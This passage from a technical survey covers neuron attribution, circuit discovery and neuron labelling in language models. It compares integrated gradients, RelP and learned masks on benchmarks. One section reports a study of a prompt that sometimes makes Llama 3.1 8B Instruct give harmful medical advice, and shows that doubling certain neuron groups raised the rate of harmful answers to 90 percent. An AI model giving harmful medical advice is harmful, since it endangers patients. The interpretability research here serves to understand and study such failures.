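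If neuron $s$ accounts for 2 of neuron $t$'s activation of 4, and $t$ contributes 0.6 to the logits, then the connection from $s$ to $t$ contributes half of that, or 0.3.

They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and removed connections in order of flow. RelP reached a faithfulness above 80 percent with about 100,000 connections, and did better than integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP worked best when the backward pass stopped at every MLP in between, so that each connection included only the direct effect of one neuron on another. Without this restriction, a connection also includes effects that pass through a third neuron.

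They also looked for the neurons that the chat version of the model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Here the target was the sum of the five highest logits, and they kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of that sum. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

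To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups, usually in a way that fitted the label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could in most cases make the model name the state instead of its capital.

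This is good evidence that attribution can find neurons with specific effects, but weaker evidence about the 257 neurons as a whole, because the researchers picked the ones with the most meaningful descriptions and chose a factor for each group. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand from all of their circuits.

### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests attribution methods on units larger than neurons: attention heads, whole MLPs, and the connections between them. Each method ranks the units, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes built from this ranking. Units outside the circuit take the values they have on a matching prompt with a different answer.

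One of its measures is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. The table gives the distances Arora and colleagues report for Llama 3.1. The first task is to complete a sentence with the right person's name. The last two are to answer easy and hard science questions.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
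| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

RelP ties with attribution patching on this benchmark when scores are rounded, though Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. Before rounding, attribution patching is very slightly ahead. Both methods need just one backward pass. The RelP figures are for its best variant, while the other methods' figures come from the original benchmark paper.

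IG-activations was clearly the worst of the four on the science questions. This adds to the doubt about the agreement experiment, where the same version of integrated gradients did worse than RelP. But the units are different, and a method that ranks connections between whole MLPs well may not rank neurons well.

### Learning the scores instead

All the methods so far score units first and test circuits afterwards. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train the scores to pick good circuits. (Aryaman Arora is the first author of this paper and of the one on agreement.) Each training step has four parts:

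1. Draw a random number $k$ of units to keep.
2. Give each unit a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for higher scores, so that the weights add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each unit's value mixed from its own computation and its value on the matching prompt, in proportion to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores have to produce a good circuit at every size. Each smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the name.

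The method is closely related to integrated gradients. Before training, all scores are zero, so every unit has the same weight $t=k/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. Drawing $k$ at random therefore picks a random point on a path from the matching prompt's values to the real ones. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that with plain gradient descent, the first update to a unit's score is on average proportional to its score under a version of IG-inputs that weights each point by $6t(1-t)$, minus the mean of that score over all units. Later updates differ because units with high scores keep more of their own values, so each unit's score depends on what it adds to the best of the others.

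The scores rank the neurons but don't divide the output among them. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change the weights, because they must still add up to $k$. So the scores don't satisfy completeness, and a score of 2 doesn't mean that a neuron adds 2 to the logit.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared many methods on the benchmark and on extra tasks with smaller units. Their main measure is faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes, where higher is better and a random order scores about 0.25. The table shows means over tasks. Integrated gradients is the IG-inputs version with ten steps. Expected gradients uses one random point on the path per example. AttnLRP resembles RelP but also passes credit through the attention weights. The next column shows the better of two older methods that learn which units to keep.

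| Units | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | AttnLRP | Older learned mask | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| Connections between them | 1.61 | 1.59 | – | 2.53 | 6.59 |
| MLP neurons | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 4.76 | 6.22 |
| MLP neurons and attention heads | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.65 | 4.62 | 6.25 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.20 | – | – | 2.12 | 5.83 |

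(The rows use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The second row has just one older learned mask.)

The learned methods score much higher, but a faithfulness of 6 is not necessarily good. It means the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong answers is six times the full model's. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out the units that favour the wrong answer, which the training in step 4 rewards. If the score were the average distance from 1, the Matryoshka ranking of MLP neurons would get at least 5.2, far worse than a random order at about 0.75. An obvious remedy would be to train the circuit to match the full model's logit difference instead of making its own as large as possible.

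Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise the problem and add a second measure, compactness. It is the proportion of examples where the circuit still favours the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count more. A circuit does not score higher for favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

| Units | Integrated gradients | Expected gradients | AttnLRP | Older learned mask | Matryoshka |
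|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Connections between them | 0.94 | 0.94 | – | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| MLP neurons | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

By this measure, integrated gradients is about as good as the new method for heads and whole MLPs, and better for connections and neurons. A Matryoshka variant that samples small values of $k$ more often scores 0.62 for neurons, slightly higher than integrated gradients. The older learned masks do poorly because each was trained for a single circuit size. These results give little reason to replace integrated gradients with a method that needs training when the goal is a short list of neurons that a behaviour depends on.

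Learning the scores also adds settings to tune. The method did well on neurons only when one constant in the training algorithm was a million times its default value. Some results vary between runs. On hard science questions with Llama, the reported average faithfulness was 2.99, but the mean over three runs was 2.50.

### Steps, attention and the choice of path

The results for attention heads and whole MLPs include more versions of integrated gradients and RelP, averaged over 12 combinations of task and model.

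| Method | Average faithfulness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG-inputs, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with credit through attention weights | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |

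The number of steps mattered much more than the choice between conductance and IG-inputs. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the average from 0.82 to 1.30, and going to 30 did not raise it further. Arora, Acharya and colleagues conclude from the near-equal averages that conductance and IG-inputs agree in practice, which would mean that activations change at a fairly steady rate along the path. But the comparison used 5 steps, too few for IG-inputs to work well, and on several tasks both methods did no better than a random order. The methods also differed on some tasks, such as the names task with Llama, where conductance scored 0.62 and IG-inputs 0.39. A comparison with 10 or more steps would be more convincing.

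Expected gradients matched ten steps of integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes, but Achara and colleagues found the method inaccurate for single prompts. The results differ because circuit scores are averages over 100 to 1,000 examples, so the noise from each random point largely cancels. One random point per example seems to be enough for a ranking over a dataset, but not for explaining a single answer.

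Replacing units one at a time was a poor way to choose a circuit. It took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, yet the resulting ranking had an average faithfulness of only 1.15. Each replacement correctly measures the effect of one unit while all the others work normally. In a small circuit, most of the other units don't work normally, so a unit that had a backup in the full model may become indispensable. Replacing single units is therefore a sound test of what each one does in the full model, but it doesn't show which units would work well together.

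RelP did much worse here than in the agreement experiment, probably in part because of how it treats attention. On the names task with GPT-2, it scored 0.25, no better than a random order. Letting credit flow through the attention weights raised the score to 1.41. The task depends on attention heads picking out the right name, so a method that holds their weights fixed misses much of the relevant computation. But the same change made no difference on the names task with Qwen, where AttnLRP scored 1.35, so the score also depends on how credit flows through attention.

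Attribution patching also fell behind, although it had tied for first place in the results for Llama's connections. One reason is that exaggerating the model's preference lowers a circuit's score in one comparison and raises it in the other. The comparisons also rank different units, single components in one and connections in the other.

For MLP neurons, Arora, Acharya and colleagues give no result for RelP itself, so the closest comparison is between IG-inputs and AttnLRP, a method much like RelP. On the same four kinds of agreement sentence, IG-inputs had a compactness of 0.66 to 0.69 and AttnLRP 0.63 to 0.67. Integrated gradients thus did slightly better than AttnLRP when it varied the input instead of the activations. RelP remains attractive because it takes little compute, but its advantage in finding agreement neurons may come largely from the version of integrated gradients it was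 compared with.

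## Where activation and attribution disagree

Activation and attribution can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose the logit of a word depends on two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{logit}=0.05a+2b.$$

On one prompt, $a=8$ and $b=1.5$, so ranking by activation puts $a$ first. Attribution from a baseline of zero puts $b$ first, with a score of $2\times1.5=3.0$ against $0.05\times8=0.4$ for $a$. Any of the usual attribution methods would give these scores, because the function is linear. The max-activating passages for the two neurons would not show the difference, because they don't depend on the weights. The neurons that Dai and colleagues chose by activation were probably much like $a$, very active but with little effect on the answer.

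The score of 3.0 doesn't show what $b$ responds to. The neuron might fire because the prompt mentions Texas or because it is a question, or it might have about the same value on every text. In Llama, Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons of the last kind from their circuits by hand. These neurons had appeared in every task and at many tokens because they are always active. A baseline of zero counts a neuron's constant contribution in full. If $a$ averages 2 over other texts and $b$ averages 1.4, using the mean as the baseline gives scores of 0.3 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$, so $a$ ranks first again.

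Attribution on a single prompt can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. In the circuit for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "say Austin" group includes neuron 8371 in layer 30. Its description, based on its top-activating passages, is "words ending in 'un'", but someone who saw only its attribution score on this prompt might take it for a neuron about Austin.

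### Which words make a neuron fire

The highlights in a neuron's top passages show where it fires, but the cause may be several words earlier. The neuron in layer 23 that could make Llama name a state instead of its capital is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". It fires on "is", but "is" occurs in many sentences unrelated to capitals, so earlier words must also affect whether it fires.

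Integrated gradients can find those words if the target is the neuron's activation instead of a logit. The activation $n(x)$ at a chosen token replaces $F(x)$ in the formula, so the scores add up to $n(x)-n(x')$. In an invented example, let $p$ and $q$ be the degrees to which the words "capital" and "Texas" are present, and let the activation at "is" be $n=4pq+q$. With both words fully present ($p=q=1$), the activation is 5. Integrated gradients assigns 2 to "capital", 3 to "Texas" and nothing to "is", the only word a highlight would mark. If the neuron's activation is negative and its baseline value is zero, the scores add up to a negative number, and the tokens with negative scores are the ones that pushed the activation below zero.

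The calculation has to be repeated for each neuron and passage. At 50 steps per calculation, covering 20 passages for each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 459 million backward passes.

ADAG, the system that Arora and colleagues built to describe circuits automatically, uses RelP for this step, which cuts the 50 backward passes to one. For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG computes an *attribution profile* with two parts:

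- The input attribution divides the neuron's activation among the tokens of the prompt.
- The output contribution gives the neuron's effect on each of the model's most likely next tokens.

If $n$ is the activation, $x^{(i)}$ the embedding of token $i$ and $z_j$ the logit of candidate $j$, the entries are

$$x^{(i)}\cdot\frac{\partial n}{\partial x^{(i)}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial n},$$

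with RelP's modified gradients in both. As before, RelP leaves out effects that pass through the attention weights, which ordinary integrated gradients would include.

Arora and colleagues use profiles to avoid what they call *locality bias*, the assumption that the token where a neuron fires is enough to understand it. To test this assumption, they chose 128 MLP neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents and found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most, for both positive and negative activations. They then attributed each activation to the input tokens and measured how much of the total went to the preceding 8 tokens. This local context was enough to explain the activation well only in the first three layers, and its share kept shrinking in later layers.

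Two details of the test limit what it shows about later layers. In these layers, most of the attribution went to the special token at the start of the text, probably because it is an attention sink. The researchers left that token out, so the result describes only how the remaining minority of the attribution is divided. The test also used only 1,000 documents, so the top 20 are the top 2 percent. For a neuron that responds to something rare, many of these passages may activate it only weakly, and weak activations could have more scattered causes. Still, the basic finding is expected, because attention has had many more chances to bring in distant words by layer 20 than by layer 2.

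Effects on the output show the opposite pattern. In another test on 100 documents, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next word. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier token than the prediction more than half the time. In later layers, it was more often at the same token. So the passage around a late neuron may not include what activated it, and looking only at the next word may miss an early neuron's effect.

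### Same triggers, opposite effects

Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar input attributions but opposite effects on the output. Such a pair could easily look like duplicates based on their top-activating passages, even though one neuron raises the probability of an answer and the other lowers it.

ADAG keeps these neurons apart when it sorts a circuit into groups. It calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input attributions and, separately, between their output contributions. It then sets any negative value to zero and takes the harmonic mean. If the input similarity is 0.8 and the output similarity is 0.4, the combined similarity is 0.53. If the output similarity is −0.5, the combined similarity is 0, however similar the inputs are. With 16 groups, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects. When the researchers instead joined each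 neuron's input attributions and output contributions into one vector and used standard clustering methods, the figure was 14 to 20 percent.

Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. For eight groups people had picked out in the Dallas circuit, the researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, as with descriptions of single neurons. For inputs, the expert averaged 0.78 and the language model 0.77. For outputs, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81, although the model had 20 attempts per group. The expert and the model worked from the same profiles, so the experiment doesn't show whether profiles lead to better descriptions than top passages do.

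A harder test of a description is to change the neurons and check whether it predicts the effect. On the Dallas question, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of about 96.5 percent. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" instead. Both results fit the labels. Setting most other groups to zero individually had little effect, including one labelled "Las Vegas Nevada".

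The labels were less reliable in a second case. An earlier study had found a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice, along with more than 150 variants of it. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons involved into 20 groups and measured how each group's attribution correlated with the rate of harmful answers across the variants. They then switched off or doubled some of the groups on the original prompt, which produced harmful answers 28 percent of the time without any change.

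| Label of the group | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest. The first has only 13 neurons and fires on the word "pills", and the second fires on the word "ridiculous". But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, when its label and correlation suggested they would become more common. The same happened with "urgent medication reminders", which the researchers think is responsible for following instructions in general.

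The choice of target may explain part of this. The attributions concern the first token of the reply, while the rate of harmful answers depends on everything the model writes after that. A group of neurons can make a cautious first word more likely and still be necessary for giving any medical advice. For behaviour that spans a whole answer, attribution to one token can help choose which neurons to test, but showing what they do requires changing them.

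### A plural neuron with a misleading label

In Llama's subject–verb agreement circuit, attribution identifies a sensible neuron whose automatic label makes the choice look like a mistake. Arora and colleagues used IG-activations on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and found that neuron 12056 in layer 19 (L19/N12056) had the highest score of any neuron at the subject noun, 0.151. Its label for positive activations mentions the token "podem", and its label for negative activations is "direct references to objects or concepts". Neither seems related to agreement.

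The researchers then read the top passages themselves. The neuron fires negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "The most common types". It fires positively, though less cleanly, on what seem to be plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verb for "to be able to", such as "podem" ("they can" in Portuguese). So the label described a real trigger but missed plurality, the grammatical property that explains why the neuron matters for agreement.

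A neuron can have a positive attribution score even when its activation is negative. Suppose its activation is −3 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and each unit of activation lowers the plural verb's logit by 0.05 relative to the singular verb's. Changing the subject from singular to plural adds $(-3)\times(-0.05)=0.15$ to the plural verb's lead, and changing it from plural to singular adds $3\times0.05=0.15$ to the singular verb's lead. The neuron scores 0.15 in both directions because the target is always the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's. Someone who reads only the passages where a neuron with a positive score has positive activations could miss the negative activations that contribute to that score.

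Other neurons in the circuit also have labels that don't match their roles well. The label for positive activations of L17/N4140 refers to "words indicating qualities or categories", but the researchers found that the neuron fires on plural nouns in several languages. L30/N11158 has the highest score at the last noun before the verb. Its label mentions "it" and "may", while the researchers describe it as a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns. The important neurons' roles also fit their positions in the sentence. At the subject, these neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the noun's number, while just before the verb they are mostly in late layers and relate to the verb's form.

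These readings are tentative. The researchers knew that the neurons mattered for agreement, which could have made them more likely to see grammatical number in the passages, and Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily people find patterns in top examples. The labels and passages also come from the chat version of the model, whereas the attribution scores come from the base version, and fine-tuning may have changed some of these neurons. Running the base model on new singular and plural subjects would test directly whether L19/N12056 goes below zero mainly for the plural ones.

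The passages contained the evidence for number, but there was no reason to look for it until the attribution score supplied one.

### Describing neurons by what they promote

The output tokens that a neuron makes more likely are another source of evidence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of finding them. VocabProj multiplies the vector that a neuron writes by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. These results are the direct contribution from the MLP formula, computed for the whole vocabulary. TokenChange fixes the neuron at a high value, runs the model on 32 short prompts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most, so it also includes indirect effects through later layers.

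In the input test, a language model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from top passages passed 85.6 percent of the time. Descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange, which use the neuron's effect on outputs, passed 71.2 and 74 percent of the time. An uninformative description would pass about half the time, so what a neuron promotes gives some idea of what activates it.

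The output test was harder. A language model read the description of a neuron or feature and had to pick which of three sets of generated text came from amplifying it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Success rates reached only about 45 to 50 percent for features in MLP layers, compared with about 66 percent in the residual stream. Even the better descriptions of MLP features therefore only weakly predict what the model will write.

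The researchers also compared descriptions from top passages with VocabProj descriptions for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 percent, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 percent had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common than these figures suggest.

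Promoted tokens can also reveal gaps in a text collection. Some autoencoder features do not activate on any passage in the usual collections, so they have no top passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to write new prompts for 1,850 such features, and activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9.1 percent of those in MLP layers. For most of the features they activated, a single token after the start-of-text token was enough.

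They estimate that both methods need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than finding top passages when describing every MLP feature in a model. This seems right for VocabProj but not for TokenChange. By their formula, running Gemma-2 2B on 25,000 passages takes about $3.9\times10^{16}$ operations for all neurons together. TokenChange has to run the model separately for each neuron, and 32 prompts of 32 tokens take about $1.2\times10^{13}$ operations. For the model's roughly 240,000 MLP neurons, the total is about $3\times10^{18}$, some 75 times more than for top passages. TokenChange takes less computation only for fewer than about 3,000 neurons, such as a short list produced by attribution.

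### Choosing by activation or by effect

One can choose which part of a model to change by what activates it or by its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared these criteria on autoencoder features in two Gemma-2 models, using 100 features from each layer. They listed the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most according to its weights. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how probable the best-ranked token on the list becomes when they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt.

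Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it mildly had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

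An input score of 0 means that the words that trigger a feature differ from the words it promotes. The feature may still have a clear trigger. The feature that fires on business news and promotes words about war would also score low, although its trigger and its promoted words are both easy to describe. The finding is therefore that features rarely fire on the same words they promote, which is narrower than a claim that either a feature's input or its output is understandable.

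The practical test used AxBench, a benchmark for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Judges score whether the text contains the desired concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1 and report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's original results. In their own runs, the filter raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers. Filtering by effect therefore helps, but by less than the reported improvement, and these results are for autoencoder features, not neurons.

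*Look Before You Steer* (2026) selects autoencoder features first by activation and then by effect. It ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral prompts, and keeps the top 300. A feature that is active on 90 percent of task prompts and 85 percent of neutral ones scores 0.05, so this step removes features that are always on. It then fixes each remaining feature at a set strength and adds up the absolute changes in all the next-token probabilities. It discards features whose average total is below 0.01, which is the total change from moving half a percentage point of probability from one token to another.

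The first step takes little compute and removes most candidates before the second, which takes much more. But the first step counts how often a feature is active, so it could miss a neuron like L19/N12056, whose activation changes sign between different kinds of text, if the neuron is active equally often on both sets of prompts. The second step counts any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. If the relevant answers are known, attribution to the difference between their logits is more specific.

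### Combining the methods

The table compares the methods by the question each one answers. "Step" means one point on the path of integrated gradients (IG).

| Method | Question | Inputs needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG on tokens | Which words produced this output? | A text, a target output and a baseline | One forward and one backward pass per step, often 50 steps or more | Scores depend on the baseline or on too few steps |
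| Max-activating examples | What text makes this neuron fire? | A large and varied text collection | One forward pass per passage for all neurons, plus reading | The pattern holds only for the top passages or for one collection |
| Neuron attribution | Which neurons produced this output? | One or more texts, a target output and a baseline | One backward pass per text with RelP, ten or more with IG | Neurons that are always active score highly |
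| Attribution of an activation to tokens | Which words made this neuron fire here? | A passage where the neuron fires and a baseline | One backward pass per neuron and passage with RelP, one per step with IG | The start-of-text token takes most of the credit |
| Promoted tokens (VocabProj) | Which words does this neuron favour directly? | The model's weights | One matrix multiplication per neuron | Effects through later layers are missing |

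For someone who starts from a behaviour, such as agreement, a reasonable order is:

1. Choose a target that separates the right answer from a specific wrong one, and write matched prompts if possible. Matched prompts remove neurons whose activation is the same in both.
2. Score the neurons, average over many examples and keep a short list.
3. Set the listed neurons to their mean activation, both singly and together, and compare the effect with that of equally active neurons that scored low.
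4. Read the passages that activate each remaining neuron most, on both its positive and negative sides, along with some weaker ones. Use more than one collection.
5. In those passages, attribute the neuron's activation to the tokens, especially if the neuron is beyond the first few layers.
6. List the tokens the neuron promotes, and write a description that covers both its inputs and its effects.
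7. Test the description on new sentences by predicting when the neuron will fire and what will change if one amplifies it.

Someone who starts from a neuron does steps 4 to 6 first, and the tokens the neuron promotes can help them choose which outputs to use as attribution targets.

If the methods still disagree, the kind of disagreement suggests what to check. A neuron with a high attribution score but a label that seems irrelevant may be mislabeled, as L19/N12056 was, or it may be active on every text. Using its mean activation as the baseline would reveal the second case. A neuron with a fitting label but a score near zero may detect something the model doesn't use on this prompt, or another neuron may have the same effect on the output. Ablating both neurons together would distinguish these cases, because the output would change only if one had been compensating for the other.
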